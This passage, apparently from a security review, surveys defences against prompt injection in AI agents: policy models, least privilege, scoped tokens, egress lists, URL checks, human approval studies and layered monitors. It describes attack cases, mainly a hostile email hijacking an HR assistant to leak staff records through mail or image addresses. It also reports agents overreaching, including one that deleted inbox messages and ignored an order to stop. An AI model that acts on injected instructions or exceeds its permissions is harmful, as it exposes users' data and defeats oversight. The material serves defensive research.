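Fixed attacks had made in-band defences look far stronger than they were, so the results above need to be checked against an adaptive attacker. Progent's most obvious weakness is the model that updates the policy, because it reads tool results. Shi and colleagues attacked this model with two hand-written texts telling it to permit more tools, and with one automated attack. They again approved every expansion of the policy. Attack success rose only slightly, and Narisetty and colleagues give the range as roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

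Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a much weaker agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The same small model also wrote the policies. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with all the attacker's goals there, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. The mean attack success rates were:

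| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and adapting the attack didn't make it more successful on average. However, the test was small, wasn't peer reviewed, and was run by a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle. The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect because the undefended agent ignored every injection there. The three runs used identical tasks and settings, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold for other tasks.

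The figure for the adaptive attack may also be low because the gentler wording meant to deceive the policy model made the agent less likely to obey, as Narisetty and colleagues suspect. They tested only one hand-made text and left two stronger kinds of attack for later: texts optimised with access to the model's internals, and attacks that reach their goal using only permitted calls.

With attacks present, the defence also cut the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the small model's ability to write policies may explain part of the difference.

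*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader independent test, covering ten defences. Its attacker uses a search like that of Nasr and colleagues, in which a language model analyses why some attack texts work better than others before writing a new one. The search receives only each text's success rate, with no information about which defence the agent has. On an agent with GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the standard attack's success rate near zero, but the improved attacks got past all of these except Progent. The attack success rate against the detector PIGuard, for example, rose from zero to 28.0%.

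This is better evidence for Progent than a test with a single hand-made attack text, but the attacker had a small budget and couldn't study the policy. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks in general succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action, as in "do whatever Maria asks". A monitor has to permit more actions in such cases because the user hasn't said what the agent should do.

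Another result suggests that the choice of policy is a weak point. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests CoDA, an agent whose output must comply with a policy. Adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate except when a language model selected the policies. In that case, they succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios, more than static attacks did, but still in none of the other three settings.

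None of these tests were designed to find attacks that stay within the rules. The stranger may not need to change the policy if the officer has asked the assistant to answer requests for documents and the rules allow replies to any sender. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent such attacks, or those that only alter the text of an answer. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as one that made it recommend a particular hotel.

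## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

An attack that stays within the rules passes every check on individual tool calls. The harm it does then depends on which records, tools and network addresses the assistant can reach. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) applies the general security practice of assuming that attackers will eventually compromise any component and designing the system to limit the damage. For the HR department, this means assuming that the model has already followed the instructions in the stranger's email and asking what the model could do next.

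The usual defense is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the foundational guideline and adds that permissions should end or shrink when the task does. Software has to enforce these limits because models don't reliably stay within them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks on four models led to privilege misuse in about 91% of cases on average when the agents chose one step at a time, and in 79% when they planned first.

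### Fewer hijacks or fewer records

Let $h$ be the chance that an attacker hijacks the assistant and takes everything it can reach, $N$ the number of records within reach and $c$ the cost of each leaked record. The expected loss is

$$E = h\times N\times c$$

With invented figures of 2%, 10,000 records and $100 per record, halving the hijack rate and halving the records reduce the expected loss equally:

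| | Hijack rate | Records within reach | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10,000 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Half the hijack rate | 1% | 10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Half the records | 2% | 5,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Only the second change lowers the worst case, which is $N\times c$ and doesn't depend on $h$. A newly discovered attack could push the hijack rate back up, but it couldn't make the assistant leak records it can't open.

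The two changes are no longer equal if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose each email has a 2% chance of succeeding, independent of the others. An attacker who sends 100 emails then has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per email lowers this only to 63%, while halving the records the agent can reach still halves the expected loss.

The calculation treats all records as equally valuable. A stalker who wants one employee's address loses nothing if that record is among the remaining 5,000. Limiting the assistant to the records a task needs is therefore better than arbitrarily removing half of all records.

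### Tools for one task

An assistant that summarizes new mail needs only the tool that reads the mailbox. If the software gives the model no other tools, a hijacked assistant cannot look up staff records or send email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that an attack targeting a particular tool must fail if that tool is unavailable when the model reads the injection, however the injection is worded. The injection can still do harm through the answer shown on the screen.

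Limiting an agent's tools for each request requires choosing which ones to allow. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) uses a language model to choose them from the full list before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary software then blocks calls to all other tools. Shavit applied this method to recorded AgentDojo runs of an older GPT-4o agent and assumed that blocking an attack's first malicious call would stop the attack. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 10.2%, but the software also blocked a call in 16.2% of harmless tasks.

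AgentDojo's Tool Filter, which works similarly, reduced attack success to 6.5% in live runs with no loss of utility. But agents using it failed most of the tasks in AgentDyn, where they discover what they need to do as they work.

Shavit recovered some of the blocked tasks by always allowing tools that only read the user's own data. The share of harmless tasks blocked fell to 8.8%, and the number of attacks that reached a harmful step did not rise. Fetching web pages had to stay restricted because a web address can carry data out. The test didn't measure the exemption's drawback for the HR department, where a hijacked assistant could still load any staff record and a single overlooked sink could expose them all.

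The benefit for current models is also unclear. In Shavit's small live test with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent followed none of 20 injections, so the defence had nothing to prevent.

### Credentials with a narrow scope

The assistant's software proves its permissions to other services with a credential, usually a token it sends with each request. A broad token might open every staff record for a year, while a scoped token might only allow reading Maria's record and expire after ten minutes. The records service enforces the scope, so the limit holds even if an attacker bypasses the assistant's own checks. Scoping restricts what the assistant can collect before it reaches a sink. A similar token for the mail tool could restrict recipients if the mail service supports it.

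Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of credentials separately from the model's behaviour by taking the request a model generated after reading an injection and submitting it unchanged with different credentials. Across 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, five small models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. The services carried out 1,649 of these with a broad token and none with scoped tokens. With scoped tokens, they also refused no permitted requests.

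As Hagverdiyev says, a correctly enforced boundary should produce that zero. The 1,649 is more informative because it shows how much the boundary had to stop. The researcher supplied the correct scope for every task. In practice, someone at the HR department would have to define the scopes and change systems that expect one permanent password. Scopes also don't prevent an agent from misusing what they allow. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice.

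A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but it doesn't help if the hijacked assistant acts within those ten minutes. The experiment didn't compare different lifetimes.

### Separate permissions for separate agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, so each agent can have even narrower permissions. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this on coding agents. One agent coordinated the repair of a faulty program, a second ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth checked the result. The attacker used text to request an ordinary project action, such as editing a file, that the repair didn't need.

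| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions to block | 46 of 75 runs | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 runs | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 runs | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

If agents share one policy, it must allow everything that any of them needs. The agent that reads hostile test output can then edit code, because the repair agent has to. Giving each agent its own permissions prevents this. In the HR department, for example, the agent that reads incoming mail would have no permission to send mail.

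Mean run time more than doubled, partly because hijacked agents kept retrying blocked actions. The three remaining attacks all came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. The test used one model and five small programs, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defence.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

An allowed command can do more than its name suggests. A command that runs a project's tests also runs any hostile code in the project, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary. A sandbox is a closed environment where code can use only the files, programs and connections provided to it.

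If the HR assistant could run code to analyse a salary spreadsheet, its sandbox should contain a copy of that spreadsheet, but no passwords and no network connection. Injected code then couldn't damage the department's computers or send the salaries out directly. However, someone has to supply the files and software beforehand, and tasks that need a download fail. The case for sandboxes rests mainly on general security practice, because Bouras and colleagues did not test one.

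Many agents need network access, so developers can instead restrict them to a list of permitted destinations. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested such a list on an agent built on a small, 7-billion-parameter model. The agent had a secret key in its context, and a web page told it to send the key to the attacker's server. Without a defence, it did so in all 30 runs. Delimiters and prompt warnings together reduced this to 57% of runs. With the list, the agent still tried to send the key in every run, but no request got out.

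The attacker's address was outside the list, so this was an easy case. Lan and colleagues note that real attackers can use compromised sites, or permitted sites that forward requests elsewhere. They also tested filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests, and had the agent split a key into four pieces to make it harder to recognise. A list of permitted destinations doesn't depend on recognising the content of a request.

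For the HR assistant, the list could contain the company's servers and the payroll firm's. The assistant then couldn't contact the stranger's server, but it could still email him, because the email would go through the company's permitted mail server. The list would also rule out research on the open web, and someone would have to update it whenever a supplier changed its address.

### Links and images that load by themselves

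A list that restricts network access from the assistant's server doesn't apply to images linked in the assistant's answer, because the user's browser requests them. Chat programs create the same risk when they fetch a preview of every link in a message. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this risk by default when people used it through Telegram.

The simplest remedy is to load nothing automatically. Users then lose previews and pictures and have to click on links, and a click can still leak any data in the address. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages, according to a tip from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Willison (2024) reports.

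OpenAI's Safe Url keeps automatic loading for addresses that are unlikely to contain private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load a page or image, the software compares the complete address with the crawler's index.
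3. If the exact address is in the index, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

OpenAI's posts don't explain how the software chooses between blocking and asking. According to Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red, an address the user enters in a message also counts as safe for that chat.

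If the stranger's email gets the HR assistant to write an image address containing a staff record, the crawler won't have seen that address, so the image won't load automatically. A list of trusted sites is weaker because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. The EchoLeak attack used an approved Microsoft service in much this way. OpenAI also rejected strict site lists because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them.

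An attacker with many indexed pages can still learn small amounts of information from which ones the agent visits, and two pages are enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Embrace The Red suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would slow these leaks. It also warns that developers must remember to use the check in every product. OpenAI's first version of the check, from December 2023, was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

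In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials of attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time against a model accessed through OpenAI's API. The test couldn't separate the effects of ChatGPT's different protections, so it doesn't show how well Safe Url works.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode removes risky features altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional and meant for people with unusually high security needs. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions:

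- ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode are unavailable.
- Users can't give network access to code generated in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can still upload them.

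These restrictions close the image path in the HR example, but users lose current web results and longer research tasks. They don't necessarily close the mail path, because administrators decide which connected apps remain available in company-managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow actions that change something if an attacker might be able to see the result, which would include sending an email to an outside address. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode itself blocks app actions that conflict with its protections.

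Lockdown Mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own list of permitted sites. Users with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. An injection in an uploaded file can still produce a false answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will leak. OpenAI doesn't report on either of its two pages how much the mode reduces successful attacks.

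### Which sites Chrome's agent may use

A browser agent can act on any site where the user is logged in. If an HR officer asks it to book a training course, a hostile course page could try to send it to the payroll system in another tab. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets address this by restricting the agent to sites related to the task. (An origin is roughly one website.)

Parker explains that Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may only read from read-only origins, but it may also click and type on read-writable ones. Before the agent opens a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, the model that vets the agent's actions, checks whether the site is relevant. If a page embeds content from an unrelated site, such as an advertisement in a frame, Chrome withholds that content from the agent's model. Any address that the model writes itself must be a known public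 one, a rule similar to Safe Url.

In the training example, the agent could neither read the payroll system nor type there. But if the officer asked it to copy her staff number from the payroll system into the booking form, both sites would be relevant, and an attacker who controlled the form could try to obtain her salary as well. The critic can also wrongly include or exclude a site, and a wrong exclusion interrupts the user's work. To limit these interruptions, Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker gives no measurements of how well it worked.

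### Sessions and memory

If the HR assistant starts each task in a new session, text it read during one task can't influence the next. Its permissions should also reset with each task, as they do in the system Bouras and colleagues built. Otherwise, an assistant that gains a permission for each unusual request will eventually have them all.

Saved notes can undo this separation, just as they can get around Meta's Rule of Two. The department could turn memory off for sessions that read outside mail, or let the assistant save only fixed settings, such as preferred language. Either option closes the memory store as a sink, but users then have to repeat background information. The argument for separate sessions is based on reasoning about permissions, since none of these experiments compared them with shared ones.

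A new session doesn't help against the stranger's email itself, which stays in the mailbox for the next session to read.

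## Asking a person to approve actions

The HR department's assistant can still do some harm however narrow its permissions are, because the department sometimes has to send staff records to outside firms. A developer can have the software ask the user before taking such actions, as OpenAI's Safe Url sometimes does before opening an unknown address.

### What an approval step has to do

Suppose the HR officer asks for a summary of her new mail, and the stranger's email hijacks the assistant. The assistant fetches a staff record and generates a call to email it to the stranger. A window opens that reads only "Send email to HR?"

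To protect the record, the software first has to pause the action that would leak it, before that action takes effect. If only the mail tool requires approval, the record can still leak through an image address in the assistant's answer. Instructing the model to ask first can't replace this pause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

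The window also has to show what the action will do. "HR" could be a display name that the stranger chose for his own address, and the request doesn't mention the staff record.

The officer then has to understand what she sees, and even a full address and file name may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

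Finally, the user must be able to refuse an action without losing her summary. If refusing ends the task, or the system asks again a minute later, she has a reason to click "approve".

### What a high acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's engineering post on Claude Code's auto mode reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users approve by reflex. Security researchers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying attention because they have to answer so many requests.

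A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are approving requests carelessly. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects all ten, and also 20 harmless ones because she would rather do the work another way. A careless user misses all ten dangerous requests but rejects 30 harmless ones. Both users accept 97%. The share of *dangerous* requests each user rejects would distinguish them.

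Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another, and the comparison is therefore only weak evidence of how carefully they read permission requests.

Acceptance rates also leave out people who have switched approval requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips these requests, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without review. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows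 any code in the script to run.

### How often people notice an attack

To measure how often people reject dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

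The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approvals.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people. Each completed three of nine tasks with a hijacked agent, without approving its individual actions. The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual. Among participants who had received only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack.

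In one task, which closely resembled the HR example, a malicious email made a mail agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence. With the general notice, 9.3% of participants noticed something, compared with 15% when an alert interrupted their work. On a web search task, where the result was easier to check, the alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. The alert was meant to appear when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would need a detector that recognised the attack. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes for the different warnings, so the comparison between them is less certain than the finding that rates were low overall.

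Participants who missed an attack despite the stronger warnings often trusted agents *more* afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. People who miss an attack also have no reason to become more cautious. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people were just as willing to delegate tasks to agents after watching them under attack.

Participants did better in Yan's study, which had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task because the agent overreached, not because it had been hijacked. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaches. They did not approve blindly, since 30 of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post about the user's trip.

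Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Task | Attacks or unsafe actions that people noticed or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Complete ordinary work with a hijacked agent | 8.6% with a general notice |
| Anthropic | Approve a coding agent's commands, one of them dangerous | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judge 12 requests, six of them unsafe | 45.0% with a short request |
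| Yan | Approve 18 actions, seven of them outside the task | 59.7% |

People rejected far more in the two studies where bad requests were common. The tasks differ too much to show that this was why, but it would make sense for people to look harder when they keep finding problems. The HR officer's situation is closer to the first two studies, because attacks are rare and she is thinking about her mail.

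### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation means that a person responds less to something they encounter repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it over three weeks with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a window listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had forbidden four permissions, such as charging purchases to the student's credit card, and had tested the students on these four beforehand.

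At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students who always saw the same warning, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its colours, symbols or animation. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to prevent the overall decline.

These students encountered fewer than five warnings a day, about a third of them risky, and only had to recognise an item from a short list. A user of a coding agent may face dozens of requests a day, almost all harmless, and has to work out what each one means. Habituation could therefore be stronger with agents. However, app permissions differ from agent actions, and nobody has run a comparable three-week study with agents, so the 32-point decline is not a forecast for agent users.

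Limiting the number of security requests may not be enough if the same software sends many other messages. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced the effect. A request for approval to send a staff record should therefore not look like a meeting reminder.

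### Designing the request

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The HR assistant could read the mailbox without asking, and a fixed rule could stop it from sending records to unknown outsiders. The officer would then decide only the remaining cases, such as whether the payroll firm should receive a particular record.

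Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful, though. One of Yan's groups received only ten requests because a model had allowed the other eight actions, yet it approved slightly more of the overreach (46.1%) than the group that judged every action. A third group wrote its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, which Yan can't explain. "Ask" is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears when someone is choosing the settings. The session was too short to show whether fewer requests prevent fatigue over weeks.

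What the request shows matters too. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 people a different version:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
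| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user then had to decide whether this broke her restriction. The advantage over the full log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last version led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, both versions led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. The extra information also took time to read, which is another reason to ask for approval rarely.

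Ordinary software should write the approval request, since a hijacked model could describe the staff record as a meeting summary. Hossain and colleagues take the tool, file and recipient from a monitor that records the actual call, and check again whenever any of these changes after approval. For the HR assistant, the approval window would show the stranger's full address, the employee's name and the officer's original request for a summary.

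To state the combined effect, the monitor must also track which data went into each file, much as provenance labels do. In a separate test with 120 unsafe actions, it missed seven and could not decide on six. If the monitor misses a connection, the approval request looks more reassuring than it should. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice when the stated effect is wrong, but they link every statement to the recorded events so users can check it.

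Developers can also make actions reversible so that fewer need approval. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without approval because version control keeps earlier versions and lets people review the changes. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, with the option to cancel or undo them, but did not test this. A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it, and few of Li and colleagues' participants did. An email also can't be taken back once the stranger has read it. The HR assistant could save a draft for the officer to send herself, though she would still have to check it.

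### A last barrier or a way to shift blame

Li and colleagues describe the user as the last line of defence, because no technical safeguard is fully reliable. Some products rely on the user this way. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

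People can catch things that software misses, but the evidence doesn't show that they are a reliable barrier. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised its detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues' monitor also worked without human help. When it could block actions, a small Llama model carried out an unsafe action in six of 120 runs, down from 52, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100.

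Human supervision has had better results in some other settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did web tasks alone and also supervised an agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid manipulative page designs, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

The opposing view is that approval mainly shifts blame to the user. If the officer approves "Send email to HR?", the log records her consent, although the window showed her neither the staff record nor the stranger's address. Anthropic itself says frequent requests place the burden of review on users. Approval can also give users a false sense of control. In Yan's study, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control even as they approved many actions outside the task.

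None of these studies measured whom people blame after an incident. But unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2% as the request became more informative, so approval can do more than assign responsibility. The criticism therefore applies much more to the bare question about HR than to a request that includes the record, the address and the officer's original instruction. Because the information in a request affects the answer, a company that writes the bare question shares responsibility for that answer.

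## What several layers achieve together

Even the most informative approval window lets some unsafe actions through, so companies combine approval with other defences. An HR department could use a probe on incoming mail, a model trained to resist injections, a classifier on tool calls and a fixed rule on recipients. How well they work together depends on each layer's error rate and on whether the same attacks get past all of them.

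### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a probe and an action classifier each miss 5% of attacks. Of 10,000 malicious emails, 500 get past the probe. If the classifier also misses 5% of those 500, 25 emails get past both layers, or 0.25% of the total. But if the emails that deceive the probe are exactly the ones that deceive the classifier, all 500 succeed (5%), and the classifier adds nothing. In general,

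$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{probe misses})\times P(\text{classifier misses}\mid\text{probe misses})$$

Companies rarely publish the last factor. The classifier's overall miss rate can stand in for it only if the two layers fail independently. For cases in between, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two miss rates and $\varphi$ the correlation between the failures. Then

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

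With $\varphi=0$ this gives 0.25% again, and with $\varphi=1$ it gives 5%. A correlation of 0.43 gives 2.3%, about nine times the rate for independent layers.

That correlation comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, who measured how often different checks on tool calls fail together. The test had 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check consisted of 174 text patterns. The others were four language models acting as judges, and 0.43 was the median correlation between pairs of judges. In these two examples, a judge's request for human review counts as a catch:

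| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

The two Claude judges were equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, and the patterns combined with one judge were equivalent to 2.06. Using judges from different vendors helped little. Yang couldn't determine how much of the correlation between judges arose because some cases are hard for every judge.

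A layer that performs well alone may also add nothing when combined with others. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the pattern check's miss rate for dangerous actions from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the added patterns caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.

Independence between layers isn't enough either, because an independent check can still miss many dangerous actions. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the original patterns weren't written for, the pattern check missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, so it could catch only about half of a judge's mistakes.

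Nobody adapted attacks to the checks in this test, and an attacker who knows a list of patterns can write around it.

One judge's result depended heavily on how Yang counted its requests for human review, which it made for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a request counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Testers in Anthropic's approval study rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a department would get.

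### Claude with and without its safeguards

Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports results for several models with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguard was a set of probes on tool results. In the browser test, it was auto mode, which combines probes with the classifier on tool calls. The table shows the results with extended reasoning. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test.

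| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 |
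| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% for three of the four models, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. In computer use, the reduction was 28% for Opus 4.8 and 54% for Opus 5. The same kind of safeguard can therefore be much more effective with one model or task than with another.

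The scenario counts often improved less than the attempt rates, and twice they got worse. With probes on, slightly fewer attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 in coding, but the successes were spread over 11 scenarios instead of eight. That increase could be due to chance rather than the probes. If each attempt on a scenario has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 200 attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time, so the scenario can easily stay unbroken in one run and break in the next.

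All the successful attacks on Opus 5 in computer use came from a single scenario. The percentages imply about 15 successes in 200 attempts at that scenario without probes and seven with them. With probes, the average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed rises from about 13 to about 29. A stalker who keeps writing to the same HR department would probably still succeed if the department's work resembled that scenario.

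Safeguards also change between versions. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, its old safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8 with safeguards, VentureBeat reports a browser rate of 0.5% in May 2026, compared with 0.08% in the July card. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times, so the later safeguards were probably better.

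A buyer has to check which of these figures applies to the product. VentureBeat points out that developers who use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API get the model without these safeguards. If the HR department builds its own assistant that way, the figures without safeguards apply. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs with at least the probes.

### Do the two layers in auto mode fail independently?

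Anthropic states that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier acts on outgoing actions. Putting the layers at different points helps, especially since the classifier never receives the text that may have deceived the model, but it doesn't prove that their failures are statistically independent.

An ordinary-looking email that asks for a routine document could get past both layers if the officer's instruction covers such requests. An email that only changes an amount could also get past them. On AgentPI, several defences missed this kind of attack.

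The published figures don't show whether the layers fail independently. The coding results show roughly how often the probes miss attacks that also deceive the model, but a test of independence also requires their miss rate on attacks that the model resists. For the browser, Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the two layers.

Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and with auto mode only one did. As a rough estimate, if the probes had missed 30% of the 406, as they did with this model in coding, about 120 would have reached the classifier. The classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out in Anthropic's own test, and at that rate about seven of the 120 would have succeeded. Either the probes or the classifier must therefore have done better in the browser than in those other tests, or the attacks were easier to recognise.

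### What zero in 129 scenarios shows

The Decoder reported the zero result for Opus 5 under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article adds that the result holds only with auto mode on, and that Sonnet 5 resists browser attacks better than Opus 5 without it.

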